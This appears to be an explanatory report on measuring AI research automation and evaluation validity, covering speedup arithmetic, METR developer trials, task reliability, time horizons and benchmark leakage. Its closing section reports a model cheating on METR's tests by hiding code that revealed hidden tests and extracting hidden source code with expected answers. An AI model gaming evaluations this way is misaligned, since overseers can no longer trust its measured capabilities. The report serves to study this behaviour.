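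Few people dispute that research needs the skills these tasks test, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering. There is some evidence on other skills. In one experiment they cite, AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. However, choosing between two existing ideas is easier than coming up with a good one.

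### How much faster would research get?

It is harder to say whether these skills hold research back. Suppose implementation takes 40% of the time on a project and a model makes it 52 times faster, to borrow the figure from Anthropic's speedup test. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes

1 / (0.6 + 0.4 / 52) ≈ 1.65

times faster, so a ten-week project still takes about six weeks. The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is 1 / (1 − p + p/s), where p is implementation's share of the time and s is how many times faster it becomes. The table shows the overall speedup for other values.

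| Implementation's share of the time | 3 times faster | 52 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.43 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 4.64 | 5.00 |

If implementation takes 40% of research time, making it 52 times faster rather than 3 times faster only raises the overall speedup from 1.36 to 1.65. The share of time matters more, because no improvement in implementation could double the pace of research unless implementation took at least half the time.

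The 40% is only an illustration, and the 52 doesn't really measure implementation speed. Anthropic's test measures how much faster the finished program runs, but the formula requires a measure of how much sooner a researcher has a working program. The speed of a program doesn't show how long the model took to write it.

Assuming fixed shares can also be misleading, because researchers choose projects partly by how much work they involve. A second project might give an equally useful result but need 36 weeks of implementation and four weeks of everything else. Before the speedup, nobody would choose it over the ten-week project. Afterwards, it takes about 4.7 weeks, while the first project takes 6.1, so a sensible researcher would switch and get a useful result 2.1 times as fast as before. Comparing the second project with its own former length would give a speedup of 8.5, which is far too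 high because nobody would have spent 40 weeks on it. The actual gain is therefore higher than an estimate based on the old projects and lower than one based on the new projects.

This kind of switching does happen in software. METR (2026) reports that some developers say they attempt different tasks now that they have AI agents, and warns that the time they save may not reflect the value they gain. But faster implementation won't help much if computing power is scarce. If every new experiment needs a large training run, writing the code faster only leaves more experiments waiting to run.

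### Code that passes the tests

Real work often has no automatic score, so a skill that models show on a benchmark may not carry over. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares two ways of judging the same work. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source software projects. The issues had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed all the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time.

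METR then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and found none that the projects could have added to their code without further work. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't correctly implement the main function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the average time for the original work.

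If repairs take a third of the original time, implementation can't become more than 3 times as fast, even if the agent works instantly. If implementation takes up 40% of the project's time, the whole project would then be at most 1.36 times as fast. METR's estimates of repair time are rough, however, and the original developers didn't make them.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Maintainers are the people who decide what goes into a project. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

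The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had already merged, and they accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. Without it, the gap would have been 35 points, partly because of the maintainers' own inconsistency.

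METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might have fixed many of the problems. The most recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so models were already getting better at what the maintainers cared about.

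Research code can also be less tidy than code in a project with hundreds of contributors. A script for one experiment may not need good documentation. But code that passes its tests while doing the wrong thing is at least as serious a problem in research, because it can produce a false result that nobody notices.

### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, leading models could complete between 40% and 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but a randomized trial that METR published that July found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

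That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both estimates are compatible with no effect.

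METR considers the new estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks excludes the largest time savings, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably greater. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

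The first trial is still a reason for caution about inferring practical usefulness from benchmark scores. Models were solving about half of a respected set of real software issues while similar tools slowed down experienced developers. But both trials concerned software development, and neither measured whether researchers reached better results.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings or remember them from training. The researchers who wrote those papers helped set the budgets, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference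 submissions.

The first question was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when new data makes a model that predicts from tables of data less accurate. The alarm had to ignore harmless changes in the data and use something specific to how such models work.

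Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had six days, $3,000 to run the model, computing power for experiments and full access to the web. It could also get AI reviews of its drafts.

The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the harness, which Kirgis and colleagues had to fix. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

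The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires, and abandoned promising hypotheses after tests on small or artificial datasets.
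- They responded to criticism of their research design by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a better design.
- They rarely started again. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course after that.
- They managed their resources badly, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- They forgot instructions. The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

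Some of the agents' ideas were good. The authors found the initial hypotheses similar to their own and were impressed by the literature reviews. One agent also found that training a model on the style of harmful answers, without the harmful content, didn't make it misbehave more generally, which its reviewer hadn't expected. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents dropped attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them.

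The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, so they had feedback that something was wrong. But a review is much harder to act on than a running time, because it may list a dozen problems without making clear which one is fatal. The agents tended to treat minor and fatal problems alike. This may help explain why these agents made so little progress while Anthropic's team of agents closed 97% of a measured performance gap.

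Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the alarm project with a different model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures. This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found and used a real dataset that had changed over time, which was an improvement, but its experiments were still too small and its paper made no new contribution.

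Two research questions are too few to show how often agents would fail, and the second model attempted only one of them. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. No human researcher was given the same six days for comparison, and the original authors had worked for much longer. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. They published the reviews and most of the records so that others can check their interpretation.

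Despite these limits, the cases show that an agent can do all the engineering in a project and still fail at the research. They are strong evidence against treating high engineering scores as enough to show that an agent can automate research, but weaker evidence about how much agents could speed up AI progress. As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, that progress may not depend on the skills their agents lacked. If most of it comes from improving things that a program can measure, as Anthropic's account of research suggests, similar agents could speed it up considerably.

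### What the laboratories measure

AI companies can also look for the effect in their own work. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August 2026. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so they may have shared the blind spots of the models that did it.

The share of tasks that AI leads can also rise without AI taking over any existing work. Suppose AI leads one of a laboratory's 100 tasks. Researchers then add 34 tasks that were previously too tedious to do, and give them all to AI. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, although people still lead the same 99 tasks. Anthropic's figure would be more informative alongside the change in how much work people do themselves.

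Even if the 26% figure is accurate, eliminating that share of research time would make research only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74), assuming nothing else changed. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in September that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The productivity gain would be smaller than the increase in code because people write less valuable code when coding takes less effort. An individual's gain can also be larger than the company's if everyone is waiting for the same computing power. So contributors could merge eight times as much code and be twice as productive while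 the company's productivity less than doubles.

METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic is inconclusive because its interval includes values above and below a doubling. A faster rate could also come from more computing power or more staff.

OpenAI measures how often its models succeed at research tasks from its own work. These tasks are closer to a sample of real research than a public benchmark is, but a success rate can only include tasks whose outcome somebody can judge. The rate also depends on which tasks the company selects and how much human help it allows.

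In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution. Weeks saved is a useful measure, but outsiders can't check the figure without knowing how OpenAI estimated the time the work would have taken without the model.

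### Measures that add to benchmark scores

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research automation and its effects, and recommend using them together because each has weaknesses. The table lists five that help test whether high task scores translate into faster research.

| Measure | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time, recorded by software | Shows which steps take up the most time | Misses thinking done away from a computer |
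| Defects in AI-written code and analyses | Shows whether good performance survives in real work | Some errors come to light only much later |
| People, AI, and both together on the same tasks | Shows whether people still improve the result | Depends on how realistic the tasks are |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score each year | Tracks progress directly | Doesn't show whether AI caused the progress |
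| Staff estimates of time saved | Lets a company compare teams cheaply | People may misjudge their own gains |

The time records would replace the invented 40% in the bottleneck calculation with a real figure. Repeated records would also show whether researchers spent the time they saved on new experiments or on checking the AI's work. If checking took up most of the saved time, a large speedup in writing code would bring little overall benefit.

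The number of researchers is a less obvious measure of how much research AI has automated. Chan and colleagues note that it could stay high or even rise as AI takes over, while some steps still require people. Each researcher becomes more valuable when AI does the rest of the work. A company that is still hiring could therefore have automated much of its research already.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies include measures like these in regular risk reports. Its suggestions include comparing the computing power spent on experiments designed and coded by AI with that spent on experiments designed and coded by people, and reporting the share of engineering tasks in the company's own code that a model can solve. The paper acknowledges that this share is hard to define, since somebody has to decide how much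 human help is too much for the model to get the credit. Anthropic faces the same difficulty in deciding when Claude "leads".

A laboratory could test the effect on speed more directly by giving randomly chosen teams a new model a few months before the others. Outside researchers who didn't know which teams had the model could judge each project's progress. The teams without it might object, as METR's developers did, and a few months may be too short to judge an ambitious project. But the comparison would include the time people spend choosing experiments, waiting for computing power and correcting the model's mistakes, none of which a timed coding task can measure.

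## How much one task can say about a capability

Few laboratories are likely to run such a trial for every new model, so evaluators will often have to judge a capability from a handful of tasks, or even one. A score on one task depends partly on that capability and partly on the task's details.

### Why one task is a small sample

Education researchers faced this problem around 1990, when several American states were trying out practical tasks as an alternative to multiple-choice exams. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analysed the scores of schoolchildren, and of sailors and marines doing parts of their jobs. In one study, children tested which paper towel soaked up the most water, worked out what was inside sealed electrical boxes, and found out whether bugs preferred damp or dry places.

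Examiners gave nearly the same marks for the same work. But people who did well on one task often did badly on another, and this unevenness accounted for 48% to 82% of the variation in scores across the five datasets, four of which are shown in the table. *Reliability* here is the share of the variation that reflects how people would do across all tasks of the same kind.

| People and subject | Reliability of one task | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
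|---|---|---|
| Children, science | 0.15 | 23 |
| Children, mathematics | 0.21 | 15 |
| Children, California's science assessment | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists, engine-room work | 0.19 | 17 |

Even a long task may not be enough on its own to measure a capability. Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995) found in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics* that students might need to take as many as 9 to 17 tasks, each lasting one to three hours.

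The *Spearman–Brown formula*, which also produced the figure of 0.96 for the simulated shirt factory, shows how much extra tasks help. If each task has reliability r, then n comparable tasks together have reliability

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If one task has a reliability of 0.3, ten such tasks together have a reliability of (10 × 0.3) / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.81. The first few added tasks help most. Five tasks reach 0.68, while going from ten to twenty raises the reliability only from 0.81 to 0.90.

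"Comparable" means that the tasks measure the ability equally well and that their peculiarities are unrelated. Ten versions of the shop game with different products would not be comparable, because they would share the same simulated customers and memory tools. A model that did well on one version because of those shared features would probably do well on all of them.

### Running a task again

Suppose 30% of the variation between models' scores comes from the capability being tested, 40% from how well each model suits the particular task, and 30% from luck. Averaging over several runs of the same task, as Backlund and Petersson did in Vending-Bench, reduces only the variation from luck. Averaging over several tasks also reduces the variation from how well each model suits a particular task.

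| Test | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One task, run once | 30 / (30 + 40 + 30) = 0.30 |
| One task, run ten times | 30 / (30 + 40 + 3) ≈ 0.41 |
| Ten tasks, run once each | 30 / (30 + 4 + 3) ≈ 0.81 |

Even unlimited runs of the one task couldn't raise its reliability above 30 / 70, or about 0.43.

Evaluators can separate the effect of the task from the effect of the occasion only by repeating tasks as well as adding them. Shavelson and colleagues had 26 children do two of the science tasks in May and again in October. The largest share of the variation, 59%, came from children doing better at a particular task on one occasion than on the other, while 32% came from children being consistently better at one of the tasks. A later re-analysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, concluded that both effects mattered and that studies which gave each task only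 once had conflated them.

In 1993, computer simulations of the science tasks had looked like a poor substitute for watching children do the real ones. The re-analysis also found that the simulations were as good a substitute as the children's written notebooks, and that any two methods could agree only so well because the children performed inconsistently.

Noise could also weaken the correlation between results in a simulated shop and a real one. If the simulation's scores have a reliability of 0.9 but the real shop's profits have a reliability of only 0.4, the highest correlation to expect is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, even if both depend on exactly the same ability. Before attributing a weak correlation to the proxy, evaluators should check how much the criterion varies when the same system is measured repeatedly.

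Luck seems to matter less for language models than for the children, at least on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's repeated attempts at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, about two-thirds of the variation in its results came from differences between tasks. Some tasks may have been harder for every model, but repeating a single task would still have given a misleading picture of GPT-5.

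### Many tasks on one scale

METR samples many tasks and places them on a common scale, the time a person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, from picking out a file in a few seconds to projects of up to 30 hours. They measured a model's *time horizon* as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and a task's length is an average of the successful times. For 21 tasks without such times, researchers estimated the length.
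2. The model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. A statistical program fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. The program finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. A hypothetical model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.87 would do as follows.

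| Time a person needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people an hour, so people can't safely hand it every task shorter than that. Kwa and colleagues found that models reached 80% reliability only on tasks about a fifth as long. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish a task much faster than people do.

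The method resembles item response theory, a way of scoring exams that estimates how hard each question is from who gets it right. Kwa and colleagues instead estimate a task's difficulty from how long it takes people. A model's horizon therefore doesn't depend on which other models METR has tested, and it is measured in units that people understand. But this assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. The assumption holds fairly well on average, and human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates, but tasks of the same length can still differ widely in difficulty.

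The meaning of METR's time horizon also depends on whose working time is measured. On a few real issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better, so a one-hour horizon is closer to an hour of a newcomer's work than an hour of an expert's.

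### Tidy and messy tasks

Real work is usually messier than a test, so Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether resources were limited or the situation changed while the model was working. On tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved over time at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

This is useful evidence for forecasting, since a trend measured on tidy tasks may also hold for messier ones. It is less useful for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold today, because tidy tasks would overstate what the model can do in messy conditions. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison doesn't extend to work such as the open-ended research that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

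Time horizons can be very different for other kinds of work. In a post on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because of the models' poor vision. Testing many tasks of one kind gives a better estimate of ability at that kind of task, but a sample of software tasks, however large, doesn't represent all work.

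### When the tasks run out

The tasks are now too short for the best models. METR has warned on its tracker since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) says that only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to over 20 hours, and that none takes more than 30 hours. The selection of tasks can often double or halve a model's measured horizon.

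METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was already very uncertain, at 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, so comparisons between models and the long-term trend are somewhat more certain than the individual figures. A horizon can also depend on how METR counts attempts in which a model cheats.

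The method is also poorly suited to claims about high reliability. METR estimates that measuring the length of tasks a model completes 99% of the time would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. Fewer than 1% of those tasks could be allowed to contain errors, because otherwise a model that failed only the broken ones would seem unreliable at every length.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, argues that just 14 prompts dominated the discussion of AI progress in 2025, and that a model's horizon may add little information beyond its success rate. The second point has some merit. METR's tasks are spread over many doublings of length, so a model's horizon roughly doubles each time it masters a further step on this scale. A steady rise in the success rate will therefore look like exponential growth in the horizon. Converting results into human time still makes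 them easier to understand and lets evaluators compare models that are very far apart, but the exponential curve isn't separate evidence of accelerating ability.

### Why most tests agree with each other

Evaluators can't tell what a score measures from its reliability alone. They often support a proxy by showing that models that do well on it also do well on the target. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others. Researchers call the shared component behind this pattern the *general factor*.

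Almost any proxy will correlate with almost any target if the models tested differ enough in size, training data and age, because a large, recent, well-trained model is usually better at trivia, programming and running a shop than a small, old one. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling.

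Suppose a proxy and a target each correlate 0.9 with the general factor and have no other connection. They will still correlate 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. If evaluators observe a correlation of 0.85, only the small excess over 0.81 is evidence of a specific link. The *partial correlation* measures how closely two scores agree once the general factor's effect on both has been removed:

(0.85 − 0.81) / √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.9²)) = 0.04 / 0.19 ≈ 0.21.

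Squaring 0.21 gives about 0.04, so the proxy accounts for about 4% of the variation in the target that the general factor leaves unexplained. With 14 independent models, the number PACE had, the 95% confidence interval for this partial correlation would run from about −0.39 to 0.68. Evaluators would need nearly 90 independent models for the interval to exclude zero, and more in practice, because many models are closely related and the general factor is only an estimate.

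A proxy like this can still be useful for predicting roughly how well a new model will do on the target. A correlation of 0.85 is good for that purpose, whatever the reason for it. But a trivia quiz that also correlated 0.9 with the general factor would predict nearly as well, so the result gives no particular reason to use a shop game.

The prediction also gets worse when evaluators compare models of similar general ability. If general ability varies only a third as much among the leading models as among all models, and everything else stays the same, the expected correlation from the general factor alone falls from 0.81 to about 0.32. This may partly explain why FM-Bench and CEO-Bench agreed so little on how to rank the same 11 models. Evaluators most need a specific link between the proxy task and the target capability when they are choosing between leading models or deciding which of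 them needs safeguards.

### Separating abilities from size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to find more specific abilities behind benchmark scores. The data came from a public leaderboard and covered 4,395 models, all of which had answered 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and recommending films.

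Kearns compared three ways of explaining such scores:

- **Factor analysis**, from psychology, treats each score as a mixture of a few hidden abilities plus an error that belongs to that test. It takes no account of a model's size.
- **Observational scaling laws**, from computer science, compress the scores into a few components that grow with the scale of a model's training, then use them to predict other scores. They leave no room for errors in the individual tests, so a test's quirks can end up in the supposed abilities.
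- **The structured capabilities model**, Kearns's own proposal, combines the two. Size influences several hidden abilities, these influence the scores, and each test keeps its own error. It also allows for lucky guesses and for scores that rise along an S-shaped curve.

The average correlation between the 19 sets of questions was 0.64. After Kearns removed the variation in scores that model size could predict, it was still 0.48. Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tests shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the largest as simple counting and parsing, the next as reasoning and common sense, and the third as multi-step reasoning. On this reading, the general factor in earlier studies was mostly a stand-in for model size.

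The results don't fully support that reading. Kearns also fitted a version that allowed for guessing and the S-shaped curve but left out size, and its three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up because the shape of the curve changed, not because size was added. Size also accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in that factor, and the remaining correlation of 0.48 must have other causes, such as better training data.

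Kearns then tested how well each method could predict scores on a set of questions it hadn't yet used. Each method learned from the lowest 80% of scores on those questions and predicted the highest 20%, which resembles forecasting the scores of better models. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for model size alone. It beat the scaling laws on 12 of the 19 sets, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the total gap between these two methods came from a single set of questions, on sequences of events.

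Accounting for model size and general ability is still more useful than reporting a raw correlation. If the shop game measures resource management, its scores should agree with scores on other resource tasks more closely than those two factors can explain. Kearns could run this kind of analysis because thousands of models had answered the same questions, which were inexpensive to run. Far fewer models have played both CEO-Bench and FM-Bench.

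### Is an R² of 0.25 enough?

Because evaluators can't test dangerous targets, Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking a proxy against safe tasks that resemble it before relying on it for a dangerous one. In their example, experts describe each task with 18 numbers for traits such as its complexity, the knowledge and materials it needs, and how easily others could detect it. A formula then uses these numbers to score how similar two tasks are. The proxy must accurately predict performance on similar tasks before evaluators extend the conclusion to less similar ones.

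Predictions count as good if, for example, their out-of-sample R² is above 0.25. *R²* is the share of the variation in results that the predictions account for. "Out-of-sample" means that evaluators test the predictions on cases they didn't use to make them, which guards against a formula that only fits past data.

For a simple prediction from one score, an R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The table shows what different correlations would mean for a safety decision in which evaluators want to find the 10% of models best at the dangerous target and flag the 10% that score highest on the proxy. It assumes that both scores follow bell curves.

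| Correlation | R² | Reduction in typical prediction error | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 3% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 13% | 68% |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 41% | 43% |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 56% | 31% |

At the proposed threshold, evaluators would miss about two-thirds of the dangerous models. To catch 90% of them, evaluators would have to lower the threshold until it flagged about 60% of all models. An R² of 0.25 can help rule out useless proxies, but it is far too low for a low score to count as evidence of safety.

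The threshold is also too easy to reach. The general factor alone produced the correlation of 0.81 in the table, which easily meets it. In Kearns's data, the average correlation of 0.64 between sets of questions corresponds to an R² of about 0.41, so questions about sarcasm and questions about shuffled objects might count as proxies for each other. Vaccaro and colleagues measure how much a model helps people, which may depend less on the general factor, but better models will probably still be more helpful with most tasks.

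In their appendix, Vaccaro and colleagues set a much lower standard, a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is an R² of only 0.06. They also give an invented example in which two biology tasks have a similarity of 0.78 and the proxy has an 88% chance of being valid. With the same settings, a proxy with no similarity at all would still have a 68% chance. They say that researchers need to estimate the real values, so the example isn't evidence about proxies and evaluators shouldn't copy its settings.

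A better requirement would be that the proxy predicts the target clearly more accurately than ordinary benchmark scores do, including among models of similar general ability. Evaluators would then set the required accuracy based on how many dangerous models they could accept missing.

### When a treatment improves only the proxy

Even a strong correlation can fail once somebody acts on the proxy directly. Medical researchers face this problem with *surrogate endpoints*, measurements such as blood pressure that they use in place of outcomes such as death, which would take too long to observe.

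In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them in the hope of saving lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers tested this by giving either a drug or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Of the 755 patients assigned to the drugs encainide or flecainide, 63 died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo.

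A badly damaged heart is more likely both to produce extra beats and to stop, so the extra beats helped doctors identify patients at risk. Suppressing the beats with drugs didn't repair the heart, and the drugs had dangerous effects of their own.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test for surrogates in 1989. A surrogate must predict the outcome and also capture the treatment's whole effect on it. Among patients with the same surrogate reading, those who had the treatment should do no better or worse than those who didn't. Extra heartbeats failed this test. The condition is hard to establish because researchers need data on the real outcome, and a surrogate that works for one drug may not work for another.

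Among language models, general ability can produce a correlation between two things that don't affect each other, as heart damage did among the patients. If developers train a model specifically to run simulated shops, its score may rise without any change in how it manages resources elsewhere. To apply Prentice's idea, evaluators could take two models with the same score in the shop game, only one of which had such training, and have both run real shops. If the specially trained model consistently earned less, the score would not mean the same thing for both models.

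## How training, cheating and recognition change what a score means

A score's meaning can also change without special training. Evaluators can check a proxy only against existing models. A later model may have seen the answers, or it may cheat, run in a different harness or realize that it is being tested. Any of these can make the old evidence for the proxy unreliable, even if the task hasn't changed.

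### Leaked answers and practice

A model may have seen a test's questions and answers during training; these are called *leaked answers*. Its developers may instead have trained it on tasks very similar to the test. If that training improves its score more than its ability to do the real work, the difference is a *practice effect*. Evaluators need different checks to detect leaked answers and practice effects.

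| What raised the score | On new questions of the same kind | On a different task for the same target |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Model does worse | Model does worse |
| Practice | Model does as well | Model does worse |
| Real improvement | Model does as well | Model does as well |

Some answers to SWE-bench Verified have leaked into training data, because its 500 problems come from 12 public software projects whose code AI developers also use to train models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test that used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three reproduced details of some problems or their official fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID.

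Leaked answers were especially useful because many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't reliably solve, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For one problem, the tests reject any solution without a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. A model has to guess the name or know the original fix. On another problem, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description left out, and also mentioned the software version that had introduced the setting.

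These flaws affect 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure real improvement. A score well above 84% would be a reason to suspect that the model had seen the answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation by July. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review that relied mainly on AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249.

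Some of these flaws raise scores instead of lowering them. The engineers thought the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. Subtracting these from the 34.1% they considered broken leaves about 25% in which a correct solution might fail. By this rough estimate, a perfect programmer would score about 75%, less than the best model. The model may have guessed some of the missing requirements, but evaluators should find out how it passed before treating its score as a measure of programming ability.

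Vending-Bench 2 scores may partly reflect practice. According to Petersson, Opus 4.7 had business training that Opus 4.8 lacked. That training may have made Opus 4.7 better at running businesses in general, or it may mostly have taught the model to do well in simulated ones. Andon Labs' San Francisco shop has used both models, so it might help distinguish these possibilities. However, the shop switched between three models in less than four months, and each ran it at a different stage.

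Evaluators can prevent most leaks by writing new tasks and keeping them private. OpenAI does this for GDPval, a test of professional work in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. This takes a lot of skilled labour, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Even careful checking can miss mistakes, as it did with SWE-bench Verified, although three engineers had reviewed each of the 1,699 problems from which OpenAI chose the test.

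Replacing tasks regularly also helps, but the new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so evaluators have to rerun older models to compare scores. Private or regularly replaced tasks still wouldn't reveal a practice effect if they closely resembled earlier tasks.

### When a model cheats

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

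METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depends on how these attempts count.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is nearly seven working weeks.

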